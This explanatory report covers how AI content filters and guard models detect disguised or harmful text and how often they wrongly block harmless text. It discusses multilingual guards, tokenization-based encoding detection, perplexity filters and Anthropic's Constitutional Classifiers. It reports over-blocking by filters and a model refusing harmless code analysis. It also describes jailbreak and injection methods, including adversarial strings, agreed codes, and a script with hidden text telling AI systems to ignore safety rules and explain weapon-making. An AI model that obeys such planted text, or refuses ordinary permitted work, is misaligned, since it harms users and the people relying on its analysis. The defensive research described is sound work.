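HaloGuard's developers eventually trained it on harmful and harmless examples in every language. These are the results for its smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters:

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| European, with Turkish and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
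| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| South Asian, such as Hindi and Tamil | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian, such as Thai and Burmese | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The model misses less in other languages than in English partly because it flags much more. It blocks about two-thirds of harmless prompts in the last two groups, which would make it unusable for most services. The English figures also come from different tests, and the developers attribute most of the English misses to faulty labels.

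Other guards miss many harmful prompts instead. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had a precision of about 96% on two multilingual sets of prompts, but a recall of 58% on one and 29% on the other. It rarely raised a false alarm because it flagged so little. Its developers list only eight supported languages, while the two sets cover 17 and 28, so some of the misses were in languages it doesn't support. Roblox's first PII Classifier also scored lower across all languages than in English.

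Both test sets contain translated or adapted material, which may not resemble what people write in their own language. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to write prompts directly in each of 13 languages and regional varieties, based on local AI regulations. Nine of the 11 existing guards it tested caught 21% or less of the harmful prompts phrased as professional or official enquiries. The same nine caught between 1% and 67% of plainer prompts. The wording therefore caused many of the misses, and the guards' lack of training on the local rules may have too.

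On the official-sounding prompts, the F1 of the researchers' own guard, BabelGuard-7B, ranged from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese, with 0.92 in English and 0.90 in Arabic. Its training data used the same rules and templates as the test, which gave it an advantage. All 13 settings involve widely written languages, so the similar scores don't show how it would do in Burmese or Yoruba.

*SEA-Guard*, by Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), covers some of the smaller languages. The researchers generated 870,000 examples about local customs and topics for each of eight languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese and Tamil. Their largest model's scores on a test of regional content differed by less than one point out of 100 between languages. BabelGuard and SEA-Guard were both trained on text written in the target language, while HaloGuard's non-English examples were translations.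 This difference may help explain why BabelGuard and SEA-Guard had more even results, but nobody has compared the three on the same test.

English scores alone are a poor guide to how well guard models handle other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every family of guard models did best in English. One model scored an F1 of 98.56 in English, and the paper describes such results as a deceptive ceiling.

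### Translating before checking

If there is little training data in a language, an operator can translate each message into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, tested this on 17 languages. It measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the best AUC in seven languages for an existing classifier trained on other kinds of text, a classifier trained on text similar to the test data, and translation.

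| Language | Existing classifier | Trained on similar text | Translated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |

Translation beat the existing classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. But in four of those 13, including Telugu, both methods did worse than chance, so those wins are not evidence that translation works. All four come from one dataset of Indian languages, and errors in its labels may explain the low scores. Translation won in nine of the ten languages where at least one method beat chance, losing only in Arabic. The researchers chose the best combination for each language after seeing the scores, which favours translation because it had more combinations. When they kept the classifier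 fixed, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

A classifier trained on similar text is harder for translation to outperform. Translation did better in only three of the seven languages where the researchers had such a classifier, and it did clearly worse in Russian. An operator with enough labelled messages from its own users should probably train a classifier on them and keep translation for languages where it has no labelled messages.

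Translation usually helps least in languages with the least labelled data, because translation systems are also weaker in those languages. Amharic was an exception, with an AUC of 0.99 after translation. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system that detects the language, translates the text and then classifies it, with 70% accuracy across 132 languages. The test texts were machine translations, and messages written by native speakers could be harder to classify.

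Some language models also refuse to translate toxic text. The classifier then checks a polite refusal instead of the message, and may let the message through. Meta's researchers reduced refusals in every language by training the translator further on translation examples. In a hand-checked sample, the retrained model translated every text the original had refused. Toxicity detection improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of online text.

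### Training costs

Translation adds a step to every message, whereas most of the extra work for a multilingual classifier is done before it is used. Training HaloGuard's smaller version took eight hours on two H100 processors, and the larger one, with four billion parameters, took 31 hours. Good training examples are harder to get than computing time. One translation model got stuck in repetitive loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. In a trial with Amharic, an automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that people had found accurate, so the developers switched it off for that language.

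Covering more languages can also weaken a guard in English. When HaloGuard's developers added translations without limits, harmless translated text took up too much of the training data and the model caught less harmful English. They then capped the number of examples from each language. *CREST* (2025) avoids some of this work by grouping 100 languages by similarity and training on only 13 well-resourced ones, in the hope that what the model learns will transfer to the rest.

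Multilingual training also doesn't automatically cover disguised text in non-Latin scripts. HaloGuard's developers altered their translated examples with 31 kinds of encoding and formatting, but 11 of these work only on Latin letters, including replacing letters with look-alikes or digits.

### Reading text as a picture

Rendering means turning text into an image and having software read the image. The spam filter *VBSF* (2025) makes an image of an email as its recipient would see it, extracts the words with optical character recognition, and classifies them. This defeats tricks that hide text in the email's code, because the filter reads what appears on the screen.

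*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports the cost of rendering text as images to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Commercial services typically charge about ten times as many tokens for an image as for the text it replaces. In the tests, an agent's total bill never more than doubled, because fixed instructions and descriptions of its tools made up most of what it read. A content filter reads little besides the message, so its costs would probably rise more. Newer ways of compressing text into images could eventually make rendering cheaper than plain text.

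The model is most likely to misread strings where every character matters, such as identifiers and computer code, and it may give a confident wrong answer instead of reporting a problem. A filter that checks for phone numbers or account names should therefore keep the original text too. Rendering also doesn't help catch translated text, since a picture of the word "gato" is still in Spanish.

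## Spotting encoded text by how it breaks into tokens

A filter can sometimes detect disguised text without decoding it. The tokenizer that prepares text for a language model or classifier usually splits encoded text into more and shorter tokens than ordinary English. Counting tokens takes little compute and helps find text that needs decoding. This difference in tokenization also helps explain why a small spelling change can cause a classifier to mislabel text.

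### How tokenizers cut text

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and would still lack new words. One of single characters would be short but would turn each text into a very long sequence. Most tokenizers therefore use pieces of varying length. *Tokenization algorithms*, a guide from the AI software company Hugging Face, describes three ways to choose these pieces: byte-pair encoding, WordPiece and Unigram. Llama, Gemma and many other current language models use byte-pair encoding.

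Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary by joining pairs of symbols that often appear next to each other. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* demonstrates this on a tiny corpus in which "hug" appears 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5.

1. The program splits every word into single letters.
2. It counts each pair of neighbours. The most frequent is "u" followed by "g", which occurs 20 times, so it adds "ug" to the vocabulary and joins the pair everywhere.
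3. It counts again. "u" and "n" now lead with 16, so it adds "un".
4. "h" and "ug" come next with 15, which produces "hug".
5. It continues until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

The tokenizer splits a new word into letters and applies the same merges in the same order. "Unhug" doesn't occur in the collection, but the three merges turn its five letters into two tokens, "un" and "hug". None of the merges apply to the word written backwards, "guhnu", so it stays in five pieces. Real tokenizers work the same way on a larger scale. GPT-2's tokenizer learned 50,000 merges, so common English words become single tokens while unusual strings stay in fragments. It starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so it can represent any character, though a rare one may take several tokens.

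WordPiece, which the BERT family of models uses, also joins pairs, but it scores each pair by dividing its frequency by the product of the frequencies of its two parts. "u" and "g" score 20 / (36 × 20), or about 0.028, while "g" and "s" score 5 / (20 × 5), or 0.05. WordPiece therefore joins "gs" before "ug", although "ug" is four times as common. To cut a word, it takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the beginning, then repeats this with the rest of the word. With the right pieces in its vocabulary, it also cuts "unhug" into "un" and "hug". But if it has no piece for some part of a word, it replaces the whole word with one "unknown" token, as Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* explains. A single symbol missing from the vocabulary can therefore make the classifier lose a whole word, which is another reason to convert look-alike characters first.

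Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with a large vocabulary and repeatedly removing the pieces that contribute least to representing the training text. To split a word, it multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible split and chooses the split with the highest result. In Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*, "un" has a probability of 16/210 and "hug" of 15/210, so "un" + "hug" scores about 0.0054. Splitting "un" into two letters lowers the score to about 0.0009, because each extra piece multiplies the result by another small number. Unigram therefore also tends to choose a few long pieces.

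### Why a different cut can mislead a classifier

A classifier learns which sequences of tokens go with which label. If "cat" was always one token in its training data, the three tokens of "c.a.t" may have no connection to anything it learned about cats.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how much ordinary typing errors affect language models' answers. They altered one word in ten. On school maths problems, hitting a neighbouring key lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 84.5% to 70.6%, and swapping two adjacent letters lowered it to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" lengthened the text but left its words whole, and accuracy was 84.0%.

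Splitting words into fragments reduces a model's accuracy less if the model has seen similar fragments before. In a test on a larger model, text-scanning errors broke words into more pieces than typing errors did, but accuracy hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the fragments following familiar patterns. This fits the idea that training a classifier on altered text helps mainly with the kinds of alteration in the training data.

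The type of tokenizer may matter too. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, found that altered words could get past text classifiers with byte-pair or WordPiece tokenizers, but not those with Unigram tokenizers. Classifiers with different tokenizers usually differ in other ways, so *TokSuite* (2025) compares 14 language models that are identical except for their tokenizers. Its results confirm that the choice affects robustness. For example, models that worked on single bytes coped better with broken-up words and with noise in several languages. These findings are most useful when choosing a classifier, because an operator can't simply swap the tokenizer of one that has already learned what each of its tokens means.

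The way a word breaks into tokens can also reveal that someone has altered it. Zhu and colleagues identified misspelt words from this fragmentation alone, with an F1 of 0.70 to 0.75. Repairing the words was harder. Their program restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and its wrong guesses often did more harm than the misspellings. The method could not detect altered numbers, because a number with a wrong digit is still a valid number.

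### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use fragmentation to detect encoded prompts. Their filter, which they developed at the software company JFrog, calculates the average number of characters per token (CPT):

CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

It flags a text if the result is below a threshold. In the example above, "unhug" has a CPT of 5 / 2 = 2.5, and "guhnu" has 5 / 5 = 1.

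As an example, the researchers used a Caesar cipher to encode a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. The cipher shifts every letter the same distance along the alphabet, so the length stays the same. GPT-4o's tokenizer split the original into 128 tokens and the encoded version into 294.

- Plain text: 613 / 128 ≈ 4.79
- Encoded text: 613 / 294 ≈ 2.09

The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the plain text and flags the encoded one.

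For the full test, Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways: Base64, binary digits, a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and digits in place of nine common letters. This produced about 120,000 prompts, including the originals. They chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers. Accuracy in the following table is the share of correct decisions when half the prompts were plain and half were in one encoding.

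| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | CPT threshold | Accuracy, backwards text | Accuracy, each other encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The researchers don't report recall or the false positive rate separately, but both can be estimated from the table. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four very different encodings, probably because the filter caught practically every prompt in those encodings and wrongly flagged the same few plain prompts each time. Since plain prompts made up half of each comparison, an error rate of 0.4% means the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of them. The same calculation gives a false positive rate of 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. The lower accuracy on backwards text implies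 the filter missed between 0.2% and 0.6% of those prompts.

If encoded prompts are rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.8% means most flagged prompts are plain text. Many encoded prompts will also be harmless, since programmers paste Base64 into chatbots for ordinary reasons. It makes more sense to send flagged text to a decoder or a stronger classifier than to block it.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested the thresholds on the same prompts they had used to choose them. This probably made little difference to the results, because they fitted only one number per tokenizer to a large set. A greater concern is that English prompts from seven datasets may not resemble what a particular service receives.

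They call the added computation negligible but report no timings. The claim is plausible because a language model's software has to tokenize the prompt anyway, and the filter adds only a count and a division.

### Short messages, code and other languages

Zychlinski and Kainan report that the filter works on texts as short as about three tokens. But an average over so few tokens depends heavily on the particular words. Most tokenizers would split "No, I do." into five tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. Its nine characters give a CPT of 1.8, which is below all four thresholds. An operator who applies the filter to chat lines should expect similar false alarms.

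In a long message, by contrast, one disguised word barely changes the CPT. A message with 400 characters and 85 tokens has a CPT of 4.7. If disguising one word adds four tokens, the CPT falls only to about 4.5, so the filter passes the message. The main test used only fully encoded prompts, so its high accuracy doesn't apply to a single disguised word. For mixed texts, the researchers propose a sliding window that calculates the CPT of every five consecutive tokens. They illustrate it on one text and give no error rates. A 500-token message contains 496 such windows, and any of them could cause a false alarm if it contains short words, punctuation or an uncommon name.

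The evidence is mixed on whether computer code breaks into shorter tokens than prose. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that its tokenizer averages 4.91 bytes per token on English, but only 3.39 on code and 3.32 on mathematics. In plain English and most code, one byte is one character, so these figures put code much closer than prose to Zychlinski and Kainan's thresholds. But *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) places code alongside essays as the text with the most characters per token for most tokenizers. Emoji had the fewest, a nearly tenfold difference, so a harmless line of emoji could look encoded. The tokenizer's age also matters. On code, GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer lags 29% to 51% behind three newer ones in bytes per token, according to *Tokka-Bench* (2026).

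Other languages need other thresholds, even if they use the Latin alphabet. OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens for an average English word, but Czech and Polish words take between 2.2 and 3.7 tokens in *Tokka-Bench*. If Polish words average seven characters, including the space, their CPT is between 1.9 and 3.2. Plain Polish could therefore fall on either side of a threshold set for English. Zychlinski and Kainan tested no European language other than English.

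A better tokenizer wouldn't remove the differences between scripts. The results in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) for tokenizers trained on one language each work out at about 4.7 characters per token for English and Russian, 2.5 for Korean and 1.9 for Chinese. A Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, so Chinese tokens contain fewer characters.

Zychlinski and Kainan found that their filter could not reliably distinguish plain Chinese or Arabic from encoded English. They therefore add a check with GPT-2's tokenizer, whose training text was mostly English. It often cuts a Chinese character into several tokens, each containing only some of its bytes. If a program converts each token back to text separately, even an incomplete character counts as at least one character. The check adds up these lengths and divides by the length of the original:

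ratio = sum of the tokens' separate lengths / length of the text

The greeting 你好吗 ("how are you?") has three characters, but GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into six tokens, so the ratio is at least 6 / 3 = 2. The ratio is 1 for English and the five encodings. An operator who sees a ratio above 1 knows not to apply the English threshold. But the ratio doesn't show whether someone has disguised the Chinese text, and the researchers did not test disguises in other scripts.

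A fluent paraphrase gets past the filter because its words are ordinary. "A small pet that purrs" has 22 characters and averages about 3.7 characters per token (CPT), even if the tokenizer splits "purrs" in two.

### Perplexity filtering

An older way to detect strange text is to measure how improbable a language model finds it. The model reads the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of *n* tokens:

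perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, equivalent to a choice between 20 equally likely tokens each time. The less predictable the text, the higher its perplexity. A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Encoded text can look strange to a reader and still have low perplexity. Binary digits are an extreme case, because after a few lines of zeros and ones there are few likely continuations. Zychlinski and Kainan measured perplexity with three small language models and found that it didn't clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones. Adding characters per token (CPT) made the separation clear. They conclude that their filter detects encoding better than perplexity does and with less computation, but they support this with graphs and don't give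 error rates for a perplexity filter.

Developers mostly used perplexity against a different kind of text, the near-nonsense strings that a program adds to a request to get past a model's safeguards. In 2023, Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of these strings had a perplexity above 1,000. They acknowledged that their method failed on prompts written by people.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) confirmed that limit in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. A perplexity filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. They count this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but the records are the same 100 prompts repeated at five thresholds for each of six language models. The prompts' perplexity was no higher than that of ordinary requests, so a threshold strict enough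 to catch them would also have blocked most harmless requests.

Programs can now also generate strings that read fairly naturally to attach to harmful requests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested detectors on 1,012 harmful requests with attached strings, some fluent and some not, and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose harmless prompts with similar perplexity, including questions in many languages, so the perplexity of the whole prompt was useless for telling the two apart (AUC 0.46 to 0.51 on six language models). Looking for the most improbable stretch within each prompt worked much better (F1 0.74 to 0.83), although the best window length varied by model, from one token to 15.

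Their own detector keeps a running total instead of using a window. At each token, it measures how uncertain the language model is about the next token and compares this with the model's usual uncertainty on the operator's fixed instructions. The total rises when uncertainty is above that level and falls when it is below, but never drops under zero. The detector flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold, so a long, slight rise in uncertainty counts as much as a short, sharp one. Its F1 score ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 across six models, higher than the best window's on five and nearly equal on the sixth.

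When the researchers applied the running total to the improbability of each token, which perplexity is based on, F1 on one model rose further, from 0.82 to 0.87. Improbability was therefore still a useful signal in these prompts, but averaging it over the whole text had hidden that signal.

A perplexity filter needs a language model, so it takes more computation than counting characters. The extra computation is small if the operator already runs the model that will answer and can see its probabilities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, which took about half a second per prompt. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to Llama Guard without lowering F1.

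This saving is safe only against the attacks in the test, which all had machine-made additions. Prompts that look statistically normal skip the semantic classifier, including the fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected. An operator who expects paraphrase should use perplexity or CPT to add checks for suspicious text, and still send everything else to the classifier.

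## When stricter matching blocks innocent text

Removing spaces, converting look-alike characters and allowing for misspellings help a filter find disguised words, but they also make more harmless text match its blocklist. How much this matters depends on how common harmful text is and who suffers when the filter is wrong.

### The Scunthorpe problem

Programmers call an accidental match inside a harmless word the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains a vulgar word in its second to fifth letters. When the internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, its sign-up system rejected the name. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) reports that customer support told one resident that AOL now spelled the town "Sconthorpe". A spokeswoman told the local newspaper that the company had renamed the town to avoid causing offence, and that technicians were working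 to remove the block. A reader of RISKS Digest (1996), a forum on computer failures, pointed out that the new spelling contained the French equivalent of the same word.

Network Solutions, the American company that registered .com addresses, used to reject any address containing "shit". This blocked addresses containing "shitake", a common spelling of "shiitake". A company representative explained in The Register's *Web name registrar bans lewd language* (1999) that many Japanese words contain the same letters. After mushroom growers complained, the company let their addresses through.

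An operator can add such names to a list of exceptions, but usually does so only after someone complains. In 2016, two decades after AOL's mistake, Facebook let a band post about its concert in Scunthorpe but wouldn't let it advertise the post.

Language Log's *Taboo toponymy* calls searching for parts of words much more dangerous than searching for whole words, but whole-word matching also causes mistakes. In 2008 the news site OneNewsNow, which automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual", changed the surname of the sprinter Tyson Gay in an Associated Press report because its program didn't distinguish surnames from adjectives.

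A filter can block an innocent name and still be easy to evade. In 2020, Twitter's filter kept hashtags containing the surname of Dominic Cummings, a British political adviser, out of its trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* reports that misspelt versions trended instead, partly because Twitter suggested them to users who had started typing the correct name.

### New matches from looser rules

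A filter that deletes all spaces before searching for "cat" will find it in "music at noon", which becomes "musicatnoon". It will also find it in "education", because without spaces it can no longer check whether "cat" is a separate word.

Short words cause most of these accidents, as a rough calculation shows. Deleting the nine spaces in a ten-word message creates 18 new three-letter sequences, two across each gap. There are 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter sequences, so if letters occurred at random, the chance that one of the 18 spelled "cat" would be about 0.1%. With 100 three-letter words on the list, the chance of a match would be about 10%. For a single six-letter word, it would be about one in seven million. Real letters aren't random, so the rate for a particular word can be much higher or lower, but long words still cause far fewer accidents.

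A safer rule joins only single letters, as in "c a t". It leaves "music at noon" alone, but it misses "ca t".

Converting look-alikes can merge words that readers easily tell apart. The Unicode Consortium's table of confusable characters converts "m" to "rn", so "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern". A filter that compares these converted forms, called skeletons, will block both words if either is on its list. Converting digits can also cause false matches. If a filter converts 4 to "a" and 7 to "t" and ignores hyphens, "C-47", the name of a military transport aircraft, becomes "cat".

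Some false matches appear only when rules are combined. Suppose "cop" is on the list. Deleting hyphens turns "co-op" into "coop", which doesn't match, and collapsing repeated letters leaves "co-op" as it is. A filter that does both, in that order, turns "co-op" into "cop" and blocks it. An operator who tested each rule separately would miss this.

An approximate match is any string within a set number of edits of a listed word, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one letter. "Cat" is one edit away from 179 other strings, including "chat", "coat" and "at", one of the most common words in English. "Elephant" is one edit away from 434, but "elephants" is practically the only English word among them. An operator can therefore allow one edit in long words and require an exact match for short ones.

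Even long blocked phrases can match innocent text. Smith reports that the Horniman Museum in London had trouble with its email in 2004, apparently because its own spam filter matched the name to "horny man". Filters that compare words by sound make similar mistakes. In 2008, one blocked searches for the New Zealand town of Whakatāne on the town's own free wireless network, because "wh" in Māori often sounds like "f".

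### False alarms when harmful messages are rare

Roblox reported in 2025 that its users sent 6.1 billion chat messages a day. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of them would stop about 6.1 million harmless messages daily. Roblox had more than 111 million daily users at the time, so the average user sent about 55 messages a day and would have one wrongly blocked roughly every 18 days.

The errors would affect some users more than others. A substring filter might block a resident of Scunthorpe every time they named their town, while most other users never noticed a mistake. On a platform that punishes people for repeatedly triggering the filter, as Roblox does, those users would be the most likely to receive undeserved warnings.

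Precision also falls as harmful messages become rarer. If *p* is the share of all messages that are harmful,

precision = recall × *p* / (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

The following table applies this formula to 6.1 billion messages and a hypothetical filter with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Harmful messages | Caught | Harmless messages blocked | Precision |
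|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54.9 million | 6.0 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 million | 6.1 million | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 549,000 | 6.1 million | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 54,900 | 6.1 million | 0.9% |

Roblox doesn't say what share of messages is harmful, but it describes the vast majority as everyday chat and grooming as rare. The lower rows are therefore probably more realistic for the most serious harms, while mild swearing may be common enough for the upper rows to apply.

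When harmful messages are rare, better recall hardly improves precision. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, catching every harmful message would raise the filter's precision only from 8% to 9%, while halving its false positive rate would raise it to 15%. For most blocked messages to be harmful, the filter would have to block fewer than about one in 11,000 harmless messages, a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

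A second check can achieve this more easily than a single stricter filter. Suppose a slower classifier rereads everything the first filter has stopped, recognising 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, about 522,000 harmful and 61,000 harmless messages would remain blocked, a precision of about 90%. The gain is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, a second word list that also contained the vulgar word in "Scunthorpe" would confirm every block triggered by the town's name.

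The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on who chose the filter. In 2004, Google's SafeSearch, an optional filter for search results, hid the Sussex Archaeological Society because "Sussex" contains "sex". According to Smith, Google's Matt Cutts defended this by saying that people who switch SafeSearch on mostly accept a cautious filter. But the society was losing visitors because of a filter it had not switched on. Users of an AI model rarely choose its guardrails either, so it is important that developers such as Anthropic measure how often their classifiers block harmless requests.

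### The AP2 scanner's false alarms

A false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are in the test. Louck and colleagues tested their text scanner for AI shopping agents on 1,000 harmless shopping carts based on public product data, and it blocked none. They then tested it on 50 artificial texts, including long product descriptions, returns policies, developer documentation, reviews full of emoji, and prose in Spanish, French, German and Hebrew. The scanner blocked six of these, a strict false positive rate of 12%.

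With only 50 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on such material runs from 5.6% to 23.8%. The carts produced no errors in 1,000, but the same method still gives an upper limit of about 0.4%. How much each figure matters to an operator depends on what merchants write. If one listing in 20 resembled the difficult texts and the rest caused no errors, the scanner would block about 0.6% of harmless listings.

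Three kinds of text caused the six errors, with two errors each:

- Ordinary policy text in Hebrew matched a pattern meant to catch commands. Policies naturally use words such as "must".
- Code examples matched because they contained payment-related verbs, as documentation for a payment system usually does.
- Tutorials matched because they numbered their steps, and the scanner treats some procedural language as a sign of an attack.

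Louck and colleagues also measured the effect of making the scanner stricter. The scanner compares text with harmless reference texts and blocks anything whose similarity score falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.20. On the 1,000 carts, raising the threshold to 0.28 caused no false alarms. The scanner wrongly blocked 0.2% of the carts at 0.30, 5.4% at 0.34 and 35.9% at 0.40. An operator who raises the threshold in small steps may therefore see no harm at first, then a sudden rise in wrongly blocked customers.

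Adding more checks can't correct these errors, because the scanner always uses the most severe verdict that any check returns. Louck and colleagues prove that adding checks never unblocks a text, so the scanner still catches every attack it caught before. The proof also applies to harmless text, so a new check can never release a tutorial that another check has blocked.

The researchers instead plan to narrow the existing rules. They would exempt known documentation sites, match some patterns only when they appear with AP2-specific terms, and adjust the rules for each language. They expect this to bring the false positive rate for real merchants to 2% or less without lowering recall, but they have not tested it.

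### A script full of alarming words

Someone can also set off false alarms on purpose. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) describes a script that seems to do this to AI models. The script performs browser fingerprinting, which recognises a visitor's browser by small technical differences. One common method draws a picture on the page and reads back its pixels, which vary slightly with the software and hardware. veritas found the script while collecting such scripts from 10,000 websites.

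The script's programmers had obfuscated its code, as is usual for fingerprinting scripts. Some function names were meaningless, but others referred to poisons and lethal doses. The script also contained a long string of invisible Unicode characters, which encoded a fake instruction for an AI system to ignore its safety rules and explain how to make weapons, attack hospital computers and commit other crimes. The hidden text also mentioned the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, a subject that China censors.

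veritas asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the code readable, and explained that the names seemed deliberately misleading. The model refused, citing safety risks around biological research. A second attempt, with an option called Daybreak Blue switched on, ended in a block as well. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, complied with the same prompt.

The script's contents and the models' responses were observed, but the motive is inferred. veritas concluded that the script's makers wanted to trigger AI safeguards to stop models from analysing it, and that the Tiananmen references were probably meant to stop Chinese models. The evidence for this is good, because a browser has no use for instructions addressed to an AI system, and another part of the script writes similar texts to files named as "analysis markers". But the hidden text might have been an attempt to take control of a model rather than make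 it refuse.

The cause of the refusal is also partly inferred. Fingerprinting has nothing to do with biology, so the planted words are the most likely explanation for the reason Astra gave. But the script contained both the alarming names and the hidden text, so the attempts don't show which of them triggered the safeguard, or whether the model or a separate classifier made the decision. GLM-5.3 may have answered because it understood the context better or because it has weaker safeguards. A fair comparison would also have to include requests that really are dangerous.

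Even so, the case shows how a safeguard can fail when it weighs the topic of some words more heavily than their role in the text. The user wanted to know what a piece of web code did, and the passages that veritas published contain no instructions for making a weapon. As with Scunthorpe, the alarming letters were there but had little to do with the meaning of the whole. Canonicalization would make such errors more likely, because decoding the invisible characters gives the filter more alarming words to find. Checking the model's answer may not help much, since an accurate copy of the code would repeat the same names.

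The security company ESET found a similar case in August, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. Malware from a Russia-aligned group contained a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. The comment had no function in the code, and ESET believes it was meant to make AI systems stop analysing the file. Security teams that use AI to sort suspicious files should treat an AI's refusal to analyse a file as a reason to look more closely. ESET's Juraj Janosik recommends combining AI with other methods, such as running the file in isolation and watching what it does.

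## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and text disguised by the model itself

In most of the cases so far, someone disguised a text before a filter checked it, but a user can also have the language model do this work. A capable model can reassemble a request from harmless-looking pieces, or write its answer in a code the user has just explained. If a prompt says that "umbrella" will mean "cat", an answer about feeding an umbrella twice a day contains nothing for a word list to match. The next user can choose "teapot", so nobody can write the list in advance.

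Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed tests of a defence against disguised text. Its Constitutional Classifiers are semantic classifiers that check users' messages to Claude and Claude's answers. The tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as strategies that reliably draw detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. A beginner trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that unlocks a single answer is much less useful. In a rough model of such a project, the researchers give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps succeed or fail independently,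 the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step project would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same trick works at every step.

### Training a classifier from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that describe permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data as follows:

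1. A language model without safety training wrote questions for every category on the list.
2. It then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invented further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
5. The researchers added a large collection of harmless text, to reduce false alarms, and trained the classifiers on the whole set.

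To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples, without waiting for real attacks to collect.

The 2025 system had an input classifier that checked the prompt and an output classifier that checked only the answer. The researchers foresaw that users might agree on a code with the model, so they also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set one up. At every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful and stopped the stream if the estimate passed a threshold.

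### How the 2025 system did

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, even when an answer counted as a success with only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product.

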